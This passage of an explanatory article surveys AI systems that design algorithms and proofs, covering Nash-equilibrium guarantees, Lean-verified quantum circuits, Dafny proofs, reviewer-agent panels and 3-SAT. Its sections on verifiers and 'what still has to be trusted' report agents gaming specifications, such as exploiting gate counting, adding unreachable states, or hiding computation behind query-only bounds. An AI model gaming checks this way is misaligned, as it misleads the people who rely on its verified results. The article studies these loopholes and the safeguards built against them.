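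SimpleMixing is the building block that earlier algorithms lacked. It keeps one player's strategy fixed and solves a linear program to find the strategy for the other player that makes the larger of the two regrets as small as possible. In the example game from the first section, suppose the row player always plays Bottom and the column player plays Left with probability *q*. The column player's regret is 0.8*q*, because Right would be better. The row player would gain 0.6 − 1.2*q* by switching to Top. The larger regret is smallest at *q* = 0.3, where both are 0.24. The column player's best reply, always playing Right, would be worse because it leaves the row player with a regret of 0.6.

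The linear program also returns a proof that 0.24 is the minimum. Take 0.4 times the row player's gain from switching to Top and add 0.6 times the column player's regret:

0.4 × (0.6 − 1.2*q*) + 0.6 × 0.8*q* = 0.24.

This holds for every *q*, so at least one of the two quantities is always 0.24 or more. The weight 0.4 and the strategy Top come from the solution of the linear program, and Top is the second output of the call. In general, a call that fixes the row strategy a returns a column strategy c1, a row strategy a1 and a weight η with this property: for every column strategy z,

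maximum regret of (a, c1) ≤ η [u₁(a1, z) − u₁(a, z)] + (1 − η) f₂(a, z).

It relates both players' payoffs and holds for every z, as StationaryPoint's property does, so the proof can insert strategies from other calls. The program builds seven strategies for each player, which gives 49 pairs to insert into StationaryPoint's inequality alone.

### How the mix gets below 1/3

The proof is easiest to follow when three weights are all ½: the one from StationaryPoint and those from the first two SimpleMixing calls. Inserting the pair (x, b) into StationaryPoint's inequality cancels the column player's part and leaves

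*g* ≤ ½ [u₁(a, b) − u₁(x, b)],

so the row player earns at least 2*g* at (a, b) and has a regret of at most 1 − 2*g* there. By symmetry, the same goes for the column player. The regrets at the four unmixed pairs are therefore:

| | Column plays y | Column plays b |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays x** | both *g* | row at most 1, column 0 |
| **Row plays a** | row 0, column at most 1 | both at most 1 − 2*g* |

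If *g* is at most 1/3, the stationary pair gives a guarantee of 1/3. If *g* is larger, the pair (a, b) does, because 1 − 2*g* is then below 1/3. When *g* is exactly 1/3, neither pair does better. Having each player mix their two strategies half and half doesn't seem to help, since the average of the four regrets is (2 − *g*)/4, which is 5/12 when *g* is 1/3.

That average is too pessimistic, because a player facing a mix has to choose one reply to it. In the example game, the row player can earn 0.8 against Left and 1 against Right, an average of 0.9. Against an equal mix of the two, both rows earn only 0.6. The difference of 0.3 reduces the row player's regret. Li and Li show that such a difference exists whenever the other candidates are bad.

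Take any column strategy z, and let A be the column player's regret for playing z against x, and B the regret for playing z against a. Inserting (x, z) into StationaryPoint's inequality gives u₁(a, z) ≥ 2*g* − A. Putting this into the SimpleMixing property gives

maximum regret of (a, c1) ≤ ½ (1 − 2*g* + A + B).

Suppose both *g* and the regret of (a, c1) are above 1/3. Then A + B is above 1/3, so every column strategy has an average regret of more than 1/6 against x and a. The column player's regret at the half-and-half mix is therefore below 5/12 − 1/6 = 1/4. By the same argument with the call that fixes b, the row player's regret is also below 1/4. So in this balanced case, either one of the SimpleMixing pairs or the mix is good. Repeating the calculation with a general threshold in place of 1/3 gives a guarantee of 4/13, about 0.3077.

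When the weights aren't equal, these inequalities can allow a larger regret, and the proof also needs the second pair of SimpleMixing calls. The worst case that Li and Li found has first-round weights of about 0.55 and 0.43 and a StationaryPoint weight of about 0.48, and gives 0.30954.

### Covering every other case with exact arithmetic

For the general proof, Li and Li assume that the algorithm's answer to some game has a regret above *r*, where *r* lies between 0.3 and 1/3. The algorithm returns the best of its five candidates, so all five must have regret above *r*, and so must every mix that OptimalMixing could choose. As in the balanced case, they insert the strategies from one call into the inequalities of another. This gives a finite list of inequalities in *g* and five weights, one from StationaryPoint and one from each SimpleMixing call. If the list has a solution with *g* above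 *r*, it also has one with *g* equal to *r*, so only the five weights remain unknown. If the algorithm failed on some game, five weights would satisfy the whole list, so the proof has to show that no such weights exist.

A numerical optimizer searched for the largest *r* at which the list still has a solution. It found a value near 0.30954, where five of the inequalities were nearly equalities. Li and Li turned these five into equations, added the condition that *r* be as large as possible nearby, and proved with exact arithmetic that the resulting system has a single solution in a small box. This solution defines the theorem's constant, which lies between 0.30953996 and 0.30953997.

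The optimizer could have missed a higher value, just as NMaximize could for a LegoNE program, so most of the proof deals with all the other weights. It assumes a solution exists for a larger *r* and gradually changes its numbers, keeping the necessary inequalities true, until the point reaches a boundary where one formula in the list changes. The remaining inequalities contradict one another there, so no such solution exists. The intermediate numbers need not belong to any game.

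Each of these steps depends on some polynomial being positive, or negative, over a whole range of values. Testing many points wouldn't prove this, but rewriting the polynomial can. For example, take *t*² − *t* + 0.3 for *t* between 0 and 1. It equals

0.3 (1 − *t*)² − 0.2 × 2*t*(1 − *t*) + 0.3 *t*².

The three expressions in *t* are never negative and add up to 1, so the polynomial is a weighted average of the coefficients 0.3, −0.2 and 0.3. If all three were positive, the polynomial would be too, but the −0.2 makes the test inconclusive. Cutting the range at ½ and rewriting the polynomial for each half gives the coefficients 0.3, 0.05 and 0.05 on the left and the same three in reverse order on the right. These are all positive, so the polynomial is positive on the whole range.

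Li and Li's programs apply such tests to polynomials in several variables. They compute with exact fractions, so there is no rounding error. When they split a range, they also check that the pieces cover all of it.

The last step accounts for the two blocks that are only approximately correct in practice, StationaryPoint and OptimalMixing. The user chooses an error for each, and setting both to δ/2 gives a guarantee of 0.30954 + δ, with a running time polynomial in the input length and 1/δ. The proof doesn't show that any game reaches 0.30954.

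### What Codex contributed

The work began with an email from Davit Gondauri, whose preprint reports a guarantee of 1/3 − 7.5 × 10⁻⁴⁵, an improvement on 1/3 too small for any user to notice. Li and Li examined the manuscript with OpenAI's Codex agent, then looked for a different construction that would improve the guarantee substantially.

Codex proposed and refined the candidate algorithms, wrote down the properties of their blocks, and developed the proof, including the programs for the exact checks. Li and Li reviewed the arguments and take responsibility for them. They write that the complexity of the proof already "exceeds what we can reliably handle through unaided human reasoning". To confirm the theorem, a reader has to follow the derivation of the inequalities and either trust or inspect the programs that check the polynomials. The programs are public, and anyone can rerun them.

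In the LegoNE experiments, the blocks, their properties and the compiler were fixed before the model started. Codex could change all three, and Li and Li say that an agent can now propose new blocks as well as combine old ones. This result only partly supports that claim, because SimpleMixing and OptimalMixing both come from earlier papers by the same group, which used them to analyse algorithms. Codex used them to design an algorithm, with a more detailed property for OptimalMixing than the one in LegoNE. The balanced case needs that property because it gets below 1/3 by using a half-and-half pair in which both players mix.

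Li and Li also spent a long time trying to get below 0.3 with Codex, but they proved no such bound, mainly because the proofs kept getting more complex. They suggest that further progress may need new blocks or simpler mathematical descriptions.

### Symmetric games

A two-player game is symmetric if, as in rock-paper-scissors, both players have the same options and the payoffs don't depend on who is the row player. Such a game always has an equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy, so an algorithm can look for a single strategy *p*. The regret of *p* is the best payoff that any strategy can get against *p*, minus the payoff of *p* against itself.

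Kontogiannis and Spirakis reached the earlier guarantee for symmetric games, also 1/3 + δ, in 2011, more than ten years before anyone reached it for general games. *Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Bimatrix Games* (Jaillet and Farina, 2026) lowers it to 1 − 1/√2 + δ, or about 0.2929 + δ. Its algorithm only needs to solve zero-sum games and doesn't use stationary points.

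Write u(p, q) for the payoff of p against q. The algorithm starts with an artificial game in which one player chooses two options, *i* and *j*, and the other chooses one option, *k*. The first player wins

u(*i*, *k*) − u(*k*, *j*),

so they want an *i* that does well against *k* and a *j* against which *k* does badly. Let *v* be the value of this game, the amount the first player can win on average when both play as well as possible.

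The second player's best strategy x keeps the first player's winnings to at most *v*. The best reply to x therefore earns at most *v* more than x earns against its worst opponent. Since x earns at least as much against itself as against its worst opponent, its regret is at most *v*.

The first player's best strategy consists of a mix a for the first choice and a mix b for the second. It wins at least *v* against every opposing strategy k, so u(a, k) − u(k, b) ≥ *v*. Setting k to a gives u(a, a) ≥ u(a, b) + *v*, and setting k to b gives u(a, b) ≥ *v*. Together these give u(a, a) ≥ 2*v*. Since no payoff exceeds 1, the regret of a is at most 1 − 2*v*. Either *v* or 1 − 2*v* is at most 1/3, which matches the older guarantee.

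To improve on it, Jaillet and Farina use the fact that a also earns at least *v* against every opponent. Suppose the target is a guarantee of ε and *v* is above it, so that x isn't good enough. The algorithm sets *p* = a and "repairs" it as follows, with a small weight α:

1. List all the options whose payoff against *p* is within αε/(1 − α) of the best.
2. Solve a zero-sum game in which both players may use only the options on the list. One player wants the payoff to be high, the other wants it low.
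3. If the first player can guarantee 1 − ε, return that player's strategy. It earns at least 1 − ε against everything on the list, including itself, so its regret is at most ε.
4. Otherwise the second player has a strategy *z* against which every option on the list earns at most 1 − ε. Replace *p* with (1 − α)*p* + α*z*.

The options on the list are the ones that make a player want to leave *p*. They earn little against *z*, so adding some *z* makes them less tempting. An option that isn't on the list may earn up to 1 against *z*, but it started far enough behind that it can't overtake the others. The strategy's payoff against itself holds up because *z* consists of good replies to *p*, and because *p* earns at least *v* against everything, including *z*. Adding up these effects shows that the new regret is at most

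1 − α + α² − 2ε(1 − α).

This equals ε when ε = (1 − α + α²)/(3 − 2α). The smallest such ε is √7/2 − 1, or about 0.3229, at α ≈ 0.18.

One repair preserves a share of 1 − α of what *p* is sure to earn against every opponent, so the algorithm can repeat the procedure. Jaillet and Farina use weights that shrink from step to step, 1/*m*, 1/(*m* + 1), 1/(*m* + 2) and so on, and derive a formula for the guarantee after any number of repairs. With the best choice of *m* it gives:

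| Repairs | Guarantee |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3229 |
| 2 | 0.3167 |
| 5 | 0.3075 |
| 13 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 0.2940 |
| no limit | 0.2929 |

The result doesn't carry over to general games, even though there is a standard way to turn any game into a symmetric one. In the symmetric version, each player may act as either the row or the column player of the original game, and both get nothing if they choose the same role. Suppose that in the original game both players earn 0.5 where they could earn 1, a regret of 0.5 each. If both players of the symmetric version choose each role half the time and then play these same strategies, their roles match half the time, so each earns 0.25 where 0.5 is available. Jaillet and Farina's algorithm could accept this regret of 0.25, even though the regret in the original game is 0.5.

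They don't say in their paper whether they used AI. They compare the new guarantee with 1/3, which they treat as the best for general games as well, and don't mention 0.30954. Unlike the proof that Codex developed, the full proof consists of short inequalities that a reader can check by hand.

### A guarantee of 1/5

On November 25, 2026, Google Research added six papers to one of its GitHub repositories. One of them gives a deterministic polynomial-time algorithm that finds a 1/5-approximate Nash equilibrium in any two-player game, according to the NetEase news article *终于轮到谷歌卷数学了，一口气发布6篇论文* (2026). The result comes from Cogentic, a Google system in which several Gemini 4 agents write proofs and check one another's work.

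Li and Li had lowered the guarantee by about 0.024, and Cogentic's algorithm lowers it by another 0.11, a much larger step than any since 2007. The article describes the new result as an advance from 1/3, omitting the 0.30954 result from the month before. The new guarantee covers every two-player game, so it also improves on the 0.2929 guarantee for symmetric games. Jaillet and Farina's algorithm is still useful when both players must use the same strategy, because the general guarantee doesn't ensure that they do.

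The article doesn't explain how the algorithm works or whether the new guarantee relies on stationary points, zero-sum games or something else. It reports that Cogentic's agents reached 1/5 from the problem statement alone, and that no mathematician took part. Li and colleagues, by contrast, had relied on people to turn two decades of research into building blocks, because they thought language models didn't yet understand the subject well enough to do it.

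## Searching for programs that come with a machine-checked proof

LegoNE's compiler can bound an algorithm only if it consists of building blocks that people have described in advance. A proof checker such as Lean can check a proof about any program, but someone has to write the proof. In the systems described here, language models write both the program and the proof, and the result of the proof check replaces the test score.

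People write the specification before the search begins. In Lean this is a file that defines the problem, states the theorems and leaves gaps for the model. For a program that simulates a physical system on a quantum computer, it looks roughly like this:

```
given     the equations of the system and an allowed error of 0.01
fill in   the number of extra qubits
fill in   the circuit
fill in   its claimed cost
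theorem   for every physically possible starting state, the circuit's
          result is within 0.01 of the true one        (fill in the proof)
theorem   the circuit costs what it claims to cost     (fill in the proof)
```

An agent fills the five gaps and runs Lean, which returns an error for each step that doesn't follow. The agent then repairs the proof or changes the circuit until Lean accepts the file. The search can use the proved cost as a graded score instead of a yes or no. An agent can change one part of a circuit that already has a proof, repair the proof and check whether the cost has fallen.

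Agents can also cheat by editing the file. If an agent redefined "cost" so that every circuit had cost zero, Lean would accept the proof. Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues therefore send each submission to a separate verifier that the agents can't modify (*Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI*, 2026). The verifier confirms that every theorem, and every definition behind it, matches a frozen copy of the specification, that the proof uses only Lean's standard axioms, and that the cost equals the claimed number.

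### Quantum programs that nobody can test

Shirobokov and colleagues at Google used this loop to design programs for quantum computers that don't exist yet. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, and describing the joint state of *n* qubits generally takes 2ⁿ numbers. That is more than 10¹⁵ for 50 qubits, and the largest circuit in the study uses 6,033. Ordinary computers can't simulate such circuits except in special cases, and today's quantum computers make too many errors to run them.

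Testing quantum programs would be difficult even on a large enough machine. According to *QEDIA* (2026), which describes another Lean tool for these programs, measuring a quantum state generally changes it, and nobody can copy an unknown state to examine it later.

A proof avoids these problems because it never runs the program. The Google team's Lean library defines a small programming language with gates, measurements, branches and loops, together with rules for proving what a program does. The rules work backwards from the goal. Take this program, which resets a qubit to 0:

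```
x := measure the qubit
if x = 1: flip the qubit
```

The goal is that the qubit ends up as 0. Just before the second line, the qubit must therefore be 1 if x is 1, and 0 if x is 0. A measurement leaves the qubit in the state that it reported, so the first line ensures this whatever the qubit was before. The program works for all of the infinitely many starting states. (In general, a condition on a quantum state holds with some probability, and the rules carry that number backwards. Here it is 1.)

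The library also adds up the resources a program uses. If a program branches on a measurement, the library counts the branch that uses more. For a loop, one can bound the average use by multiplying the use per pass by the expected number of passes, so a loop that uses 10 units per pass and succeeds half the time uses 20 on average. For most of the problems, the score is the number of qubits times the number of *T gates*, operations that require especially many resources on error-corrected machines.

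### Wikis and conferences for agents

Each researcher ran a separate team of agents and chose its models and organization. The researchers put their expertise into the specification and didn't steer the search once it was running. The teams shared their work through a wiki, which held the best circuit so far, reusable pieces of proof, and notes on promising ideas and dead ends. A new circuit normally had to cut the cost by at least 5% to be added, so that the other teams didn't have to keep adapting to tiny improvements.

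The agents also met in an online forum every four hours to criticize one another's ideas. Nothing posted there counted as a result until somebody had proved it. In the chemistry problem described below, the largest single saving, 34%, began as one team's forum proposal, which a second team refined and proved. Elsewhere, a note proving that a certain shortcut fails stopped two proposals from other teams.

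Machine-checked proofs suit this kind of collaboration because a team can build on another's circuit without reviewing it. Shirobokov and colleagues traced the source of the ideas behind each improvement. Averaged over the three scientific problems, 61% of the cost reduction came from a team's own ideas, 24% from the forum and 15% from the wiki. The share that came from other teams ranged from 13% to 63%. These figures don't show how much one team with the whole budget would have reduced the cost.

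### The gains and their baselines

One of the five problems is parallel search. Grover's quantum algorithm finds a marked item among a million with about 785 queries, while an ordinary search needs half a million on average. In the parallel version, a program makes up to *m* queries at once and tries to find one or all of *k* marked items in as few rounds as possible. Shirobokov and colleagues compared the new programs with the best published method for each of 121 combinations of *m* and *k*. The new programs cut the number of rounds by a factor of up to 1.22 for finding one item and up to 2.57 for finding all of them (the abstract gives an older figure of 1.4). The strongest older methods for several items run *m* separate searches. The new programs can link those searches, so *m* separate quantum computers couldn't use the improvement.

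The arithmetic problem is to compute the arcsine of a 25-bit number, a step in loading data into a quantum computer. The baseline is a 2018 circuit by Häner, Roetteler and Svore that uses 245 qubits and at least 440,576 T gates. The new circuit uses 100 qubits and 3,698 T gates, so the product of the two counts is 290 times smaller, and it is about eight times as accurate.

Most of this gain didn't need proofs. Circuits built only from certain gates are easy to simulate, and a search that used fast tests on such circuits had already cut the baseline's resource use by a factor of 217. The agents that worked in Lean then cut it by another quarter, partly with gates that the fast tests can't handle. The baseline is also old, and Shirobokov and colleagues note that a recent square-root circuit would reduce its resource use by up to a factor of three, which would shrink the gain to a factor of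 about 100.

For the three simulations, the researchers started from published estimates and in two cases improved them before comparing:

- **Fusion:** how fast a particle loses energy in hydrogen fuel. The baseline is a 2024 estimate by Rubin and colleagues.
- **Photochemistry:** one femtosecond in the life of a molecule with 47 nuclei and 187 electrons. The baseline is a 2026 estimate by Pocrnic and colleagues, with a better formula that two of them published later.
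- **Drug metabolism:** the energy levels of an enzyme that breaks down medicines. The baseline is an estimate by Low and colleagues, whose cost the researchers roughly halved by adding newer techniques.

| Problem | Baseline: qubits × T gates | New circuit: qubits × T gates | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arcsine | 245 × 441 thousand | 100 × 3.7 thousand | 290 |
| Fusion | 5,650 × 959 billion | 4,338 × 106 billion | 11.8 |
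| Photochemistry | 6,198 × 804 billion | 6,033 × 100 billion | 8.2 |
| Drug metabolism | 481 × 2.26 billion | 333 × 1.31 billion | 2.5 |

The updated baselines make the last two comparisons fairer. The drug-metabolism circuit needs 2.5 times fewer resources than its updated baseline, whereas the reduction would have been 5.2 times against the published estimate. Earlier work had already suggested the circuit's main idea, mixing two ways of storing an index, and the agents carried it out and proved it.

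The fusion result comes from a more surprising idea. The number of steps in the simulation grows with the total strength of the interactions, counted over every state that the qubits can represent, including impossible ones. By the Pauli exclusion principle, at most two electrons can occupy the same point in space. For a point with *n* electrons, the simulation needs the quantity 1 − *n*, but the agents' circuit computes cos(π*n*/2):

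| Electrons at the point | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − *n* | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| cos(π*n*/2) | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The two rows agree in every case that can occur, and the cosine never exceeds 1. The circuit is wrong for three electrons at one point, but the specification covers only states that obey the exclusion principle, and the Lean proof shows that this never happens in those states. This trick, together with a different way of representing the electrons' positions, cut the number of steps by a factor of 12.8, although each step needs 1.42 times as many T gates.

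The baseline for the photochemistry problem gives a correct result for every state, including impossible ones, so the specification requires this too. The agents therefore couldn't use the same trick there.

### Proving how long a random search takes

Lean can also check proofs about the running times of algorithms that make random choices. In *Agentic Algorithm Design*, Lehre (2026) had language models design algorithms that look for the best string of *n* bits. Each algorithm proposes a string, gets its score and proposes another, and its running time is the number of strings it tries before reaching the best one. A simple *evolutionary algorithm* stores one string, makes a new one by flipping each bit with a small probability, and replaces the old string if the new one is no worse.

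The pipeline never runs the algorithms to compare them. The agent first describes a design in words and writes it in Lean. It must then prove some basic facts, for example that the algorithm can reach every string and reacts to the scores. Next it defines a *potential*, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far the algorithm is from its goal and is 0 only when it gets there. For every state that the algorithm can reach before then, the agent has to prove three things about the next step:

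- With probability at least *p*, the potential falls by at least ε.
- With probability at most *p*/2, it rises.
- With probability at most ε*p*/4, it rises by more than ε.

The potential then falls by at least *p*ε − (*p*/2)ε − ε*p*/4 = ε*p*/4 per step on average. It starts at 1 or below, so the expected running time is at most 4/(ε*p*).

In one test problem, a string's score is the number of bits that match a hidden string before the first mismatch, in a hidden order. The agent's algorithm flips each bit with probability 1/(score + 2), and the agent proved a bound of 4(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)², or 4.2 million tries for *n* = 100. Lehre then added a standard inequality to the background material, and with it the agent chose the same flipping rule but proved a bound of 4e(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2), about 112,000 tries. The true figure is around 6,800. All three figures are for essentially the same algorithm,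 so a machine-checked bound can be far above the true figure.

Of 15 runs with frontier models, 12 ended with a checked bound on the running time. In nine of these, the bound was polynomial and the algorithm spelled out all of its calculations. One of the problems was new, so the model couldn't have memorized a solution. Its bits stand for places on a ring in a hidden order, and the task is to select as many places as possible without selecting two neighbours. The simple evolutionary algorithm needs exponential time. The agent's algorithm selects two places at a time and uses the score to tell whether they are neighbours. It traces the ring this way, colours the places alternately and submits the places of one colour. This takes about *n*² tries.

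When Lehre replaced the stages with a single request, the same model returned pure random guessing for the ring problem, with a proof that guessing takes about 2ⁿ/2 tries. Smaller open models failed in all 14 recent runs on the easiest problem. Because of the cost, Lehre didn't repeat the frontier runs often enough for statistical analysis, so the success rate of 12 out of 15 is only a rough estimate. The runs also started from random guessing, which is easy to beat, and one of the 12 completed runs improved on it only by a constant factor.

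### What the proof step costs

A machine-checked proof usually needs more than the mathematical argument. The 2-approximation proof for first-fit, for example, needs an *invariant*, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. "First-fit has used at most twice the optimal number of bins" is true after every step, but a checker can't use it as an invariant. Suppose four bins of capacity 10 each hold an item of size 1 and one of size 2. Two bins would be enough, so the condition holds. An item of size 8 then arrives and needs a fifth bin, but two bins would still be enough for all the items, so the condition fails.

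First-fit never reaches that state, but the proof needs a condition that rules it out. The condition "at most one bin is half full or less" does this, and every step preserves it. If such a bin exists, an item of at most half the capacity fits into it, so first-fit doesn't open another. A larger item makes any new bin more than half full. The bound of 2 follows from this condition.

Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny*, measured how much work it takes to turn known algorithms into programs with machine-checked proofs. Dafny is a programming language whose verifier turns a program and its invariants into logical formulas for a solver called Z3 to check. Anthropic's Claude models wrote the programs, invariants and proofs for 37 published algorithms, mostly for networks. After people approved a formal contract for each algorithm, the software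 blocked any change to the contract.

The finished files have about 74,500 lines and 2,371 lemmas (small auxiliary theorems), an average of roughly 2,000 lines per algorithm. Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm took 456 lines, and a test of whether a network stays connected when any two nodes fail took 9,731. A related algorithm was still unfinished at 16,658 lines. The finished proofs show that each program stops with a correct result, but not how long it takes.

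For 19 of the 37 algorithms, the proof was complete within a day of the first commit. Another 13 took a month or more. The time taken had little to do with difficulty: a 274-line proof took 55 days, while a 3,285-line proof of Edmonds' blossom algorithm, a famously intricate method for pairing up nodes, took one day. Several early proofs stalled for weeks until the researchers added tools that showed where the solver was doing the most work.

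One such tool looks for faulty conditions like the one above. It takes a state from a real run, changes it slightly, and checks whether the next step breaks the proposed invariant. Other problems came from Z3, which can run out of time when given too many facts at once. For one algorithm, hiding definitions that a step didn't need reduced the solver's work by a factor of 15 and eliminated all 36 timeouts.

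New algorithms would probably cost more, because the models may have seen these algorithms and their proofs in training, and for Edmonds' algorithm they could draw on a detailed existing proof. Wesselink and colleagues also did not compare the models with people doing the same work by hand.

### What still has to be trusted

A proof checker can't detect when a specification requires the wrong thing. In the drug-metabolism problem, for example, suppose the specification had required only the enzyme's lowest energy, to within 0.001 units. A circuit with no gates could satisfy it by always outputting the same number, if somebody had already found that number by other means. The theorem would be true, and Lean would accept the proof.

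Shirobokov and colleagues therefore require one circuit to work for every energy level up to 0.1 units above the lowest. A circuit that always gives the same answer cannot meet this requirement, because its answer would have to be within 0.001 of the lowest level and also at most 0.001 below a level that is 0.1 higher.

Agents did find loopholes. Some lowered their score without improving the circuit by exploiting how a specification counted one type of gate, and the researchers then revised the specification. An early version of Lehre's pipeline required the agent to prove that its algorithm does not always guess at random. A model met this requirement by adding an unreachable state in which the algorithm would do something else, so Lehre restricted the requirement to reachable states.

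A checked bound can also understate an algorithm's running time, because Lehre counts only the strings the algorithm tries and ignores any calculation between tries. For the problem of finding the smallest vertex cover of a network, an agent used this to get a checked bound that grows like *n*³. Its algorithm queries every pair of nodes to learn the whole network, works out the smallest cover without further queries, and submits it. The problem is NP-hard, so working out the cover may take exponential time. The Lean file gives no method for doing so, because it defines the result only as a smallest cover. The parallel search results likewise count only queries.

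Multiplying the number of qubits by the number of T gates is also a simplification, since some future machines may run many T gates at once. This affects the conclusions less, because each of the three simulation circuits uses fewer qubits and fewer T gates than its baseline.

Bugs in the checker are a smaller worry, at least with Lean, where only a small kernel has to be correct. Dafny relies on Z3, a much larger program, and does not check Z3's answers separately.

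The gap between the proof and a working machine is much wider. The photochemistry circuit contains more than three million finely tuned rotations. The Lean proof shows that suitable rotations exist but doesn't list them, and nobody has computed them yet for this circuit or its baseline. The proofs also assume qubits that never fail, and leave out the error correction and layout needed to make real qubits reliable. Early error-corrected machines should manage around a million operations, while the three simulations need between 1.3 billion and 106 billion T gates.

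For ordinary computers, a proof can reach closer to the hardware. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) describes how Google's AlphaProof Code agents verified the core cryptography of the messaging app Signal down to the machine instructions. The proof has more than three million lines, about 40 times as many as all 37 Dafny files together. Even a proof at that level depends on the processor matching a written description of what each instruction does.

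## Models that write the algorithm and the proof together

A language model can also start from a problem described in words, invent an algorithm, and prove its bound in ordinary mathematical prose. It needs no building blocks, score or formal specification. But errors in a prose proof can be hard to see, so people or other models have to check it, or a model has to translate it into Lean, which can then check it.

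### Panels of model reviewers

Algorithmist, a system built on GitHub Copilot, copies the way that journals review papers. Kulkarni (2026), in *Early Discoveries of Algorithm II*, describes its loop:

1. A theory agent reads a source paper, proposes an algorithm and writes a proof of its guarantee.
2. An implementation agent turns the algorithm into code, chooses the numbers that the proof left open and designs experiments.
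3. Several reviewer agents each look for one kind of fault. One searches the proof for gaps and missing cases, another asks whether the idea is new, and another compares the code with the proof.
4. The first two agents read the reviews and revise their work, and the loop repeats.

Algorithmist worked on problems where tests are a poor substitute for proof, such as *differential privacy*. A program that publishes statistics about people is differentially private if adding or removing one person's data hardly changes what it may publish. For every such pair of data sets and every set S of possible outputs, it must satisfy

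P(output in S, with the person) ≤ e^ε × P(output in S, without the person) + δ,

where ε and δ are small numbers. If ε is 0.1 and δ is 0, no output can be more than about 1.11 times as likely with the person as without. This is a universal claim, so no number of tests can establish it.

One task was to publish phrases that many people have used while keeping each person's text private. The standard method publishes single words first, then two-word phrases, and so on. Algorithmist's version uses the phrases published at one length to decide which longer ones to consider and how strict to be with each. This causes no further loss of privacy, because the choice depends only on information that is already public. On four data sets, Algorithmist's version scored between 5% and 84% higher on usefulness than the standard method.

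In 2020, Gopi and colleagues published several private methods for releasing a list of items. Algorithmist found a mistake that people had missed in the privacy proof of one of them, and constructed a counterexample with only three items that anyone can check directly. A statistical audit then showed that the code also broke the promised privacy limit.

The phrase method's privacy guarantee is a universal claim, and confidence in its proof depends on the reviewers. Kulkarni writes that the panels make proofs much more reliable but, like human peer review, can't guarantee that a proof is correct. Adding reviewers may help less than expected, because copies of the same model tend to miss the same errors. If three reviewers each missed one error in ten independently, all three would miss only one in a thousand. With copies of the same model, that share could be close to one in ten.

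Cogentic, the Google system that found the algorithm for 1/5-approximate equilibria, divides the work differently. A coordinator assigns parts of a problem to several provers that work in parallel. Two layers of checkers examine their results, and a ledger stores the lemmas that pass so that other provers can use them without proving them again. One false lemma in the ledger can invalidate every proof that uses it. Shirobokov and colleagues avoided this problem in their quantum work because Lean had checked every circuit that the teams shared.

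Checking is especially important because most attempts fail. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts with solutions to 372 open problems in mathematics and computer science. According to *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026), its models had solved fewer than 10% of the problems they were given, so they must have tried more than 3,700. If a reliable check removes the failures, a low success rate wastes only computing time. Without one, readers would have to find the few hundred correct proofs among thousands of plausible ones.

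### 3-SAT as a problem about tables

The best-known algorithm to come from this approach solves 3-SAT, the problem that SAT solvers handle, but with at most three variables per clause. Trying every assignment of *n* variables takes 2ⁿ steps, and the best older algorithms take about 2^(0.39*n*). In 1999 Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed the *exponential time hypothesis*, which states that such improvements have a limit because, for some constant *c* above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps.

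In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an algorithm that refutes the hypothesis. Both run in 2^o(*n*) steps, which means that for every positive constant *c*, they need fewer than 2^(*cn*) steps once *n* is large enough. According to Anthropic's paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, an internal Claude model found the core idea with no human input. Both algorithms also count the satisfying assignments, which 3-SAT does not require.

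Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, explains how Anthropic's version works. It turns counting into a problem about tables. A small example has three clauses, which share one variable in each pair:

- A: x or y
- B: not y, or z
- C: not z, or x

Each clause becomes a table with a 1 where the clause holds and a 0 where it doesn't. The number of satisfying assignments is the sum of A(x, y) × B(y, z) × C(z, x) over all values of x, y and z, because a product is 1 only if all three clauses hold. This sum is also what one gets by multiplying the three tables as matrices and adding up the diagonal:

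```
A = 0 1    B = 1 1    C = 1 1    A·B·C = 0 1
    1 1        0 1        0 1            1 3
```

The diagonal adds up to 0 + 3 = 3, and there are indeed three satisfying assignments, all with x true.

The same method works for a long formula if one divides its clauses into three groups so that each pair shares a third of the variables. The tables then have 2^(*n*/3) rows and columns. Since matrix multiplication has the exponent 9/4, counting takes about 2^(9/4 × *n*/3) = 2^(0.75*n*) steps instead of 2ⁿ.

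In most formulas a variable occurs in many clauses, so the groups need several copies of it and tests that the copies agree. The number of shared bits, *S*, can therefore be thousands of times larger than *n*, which makes a running time of 2^(0.75*S*) useless. To beat the older algorithms on general formulas, the factor in front of *S* has to fall to about 0.0001.

More groups allow a smaller factor, but older methods soon reach a limit. They merge two groups at a time, summing over the bits that the two share, until one is left. At some point a merged group must contain between a third and two thirds of the original *K* groups. It has the fewest links to the remaining groups when it contains exactly a third or two thirds. Even then it has (*K*/3) × (2*K*/3) links to them, which is 4/9 of the roughly *K*²/2 links in total. Its table needs an entry for every setting of the bits on those links,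 so the method takes at least 2^(4*S*/9) steps.

### How the new algorithm gets past the limit

The new idea is to rewrite the tests that the copies agree. For two copies *s* and *t* of one bit, the test gives 1 if they are equal and 0 if not, and it equals

½ + ½ × (−1)^*s* × (−1)^*t*.

If the bits agree, this is ½ + ½ = 1, and otherwise it is ½ − ½ = 0. Each of the two terms separates the part with *s* from the part with *t*, so the link between the groups has disappeared. This identity gains nothing, because it doubles the number of terms for every bit. Anthropic's algorithm uses more elaborate identities that rewrite the tests on several links at once as a sum of terms with plus and minus signs. Each term has its own merging order that takes little computation, while the older methods had to use one order for everything.

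A single round of rewriting gives a small speedup. With four groups and *N* possible settings of the bits on each of the six links, trying every combination takes *N*⁶ steps, and merging in one fixed order takes at least *N*⁴. Majdoddin calculates that one round of rewriting takes about *N*^3.93.

The algorithm makes this gain large by repeating it. Each level of the recursion squares the number of groups and multiplies the factor in front of *S* by a constant, about 0.71 (or 1/√2) in the best version. Two levels therefore halve the factor, and they also make the logarithm of *K* four times as large. So the factor shrinks like 1/√(log *K*). Since every link needs at least one bit, *K* can be at most about √(2*S*), and log *K* is then about half of log *S*. For a formula with *m* clauses, this gives a running time of

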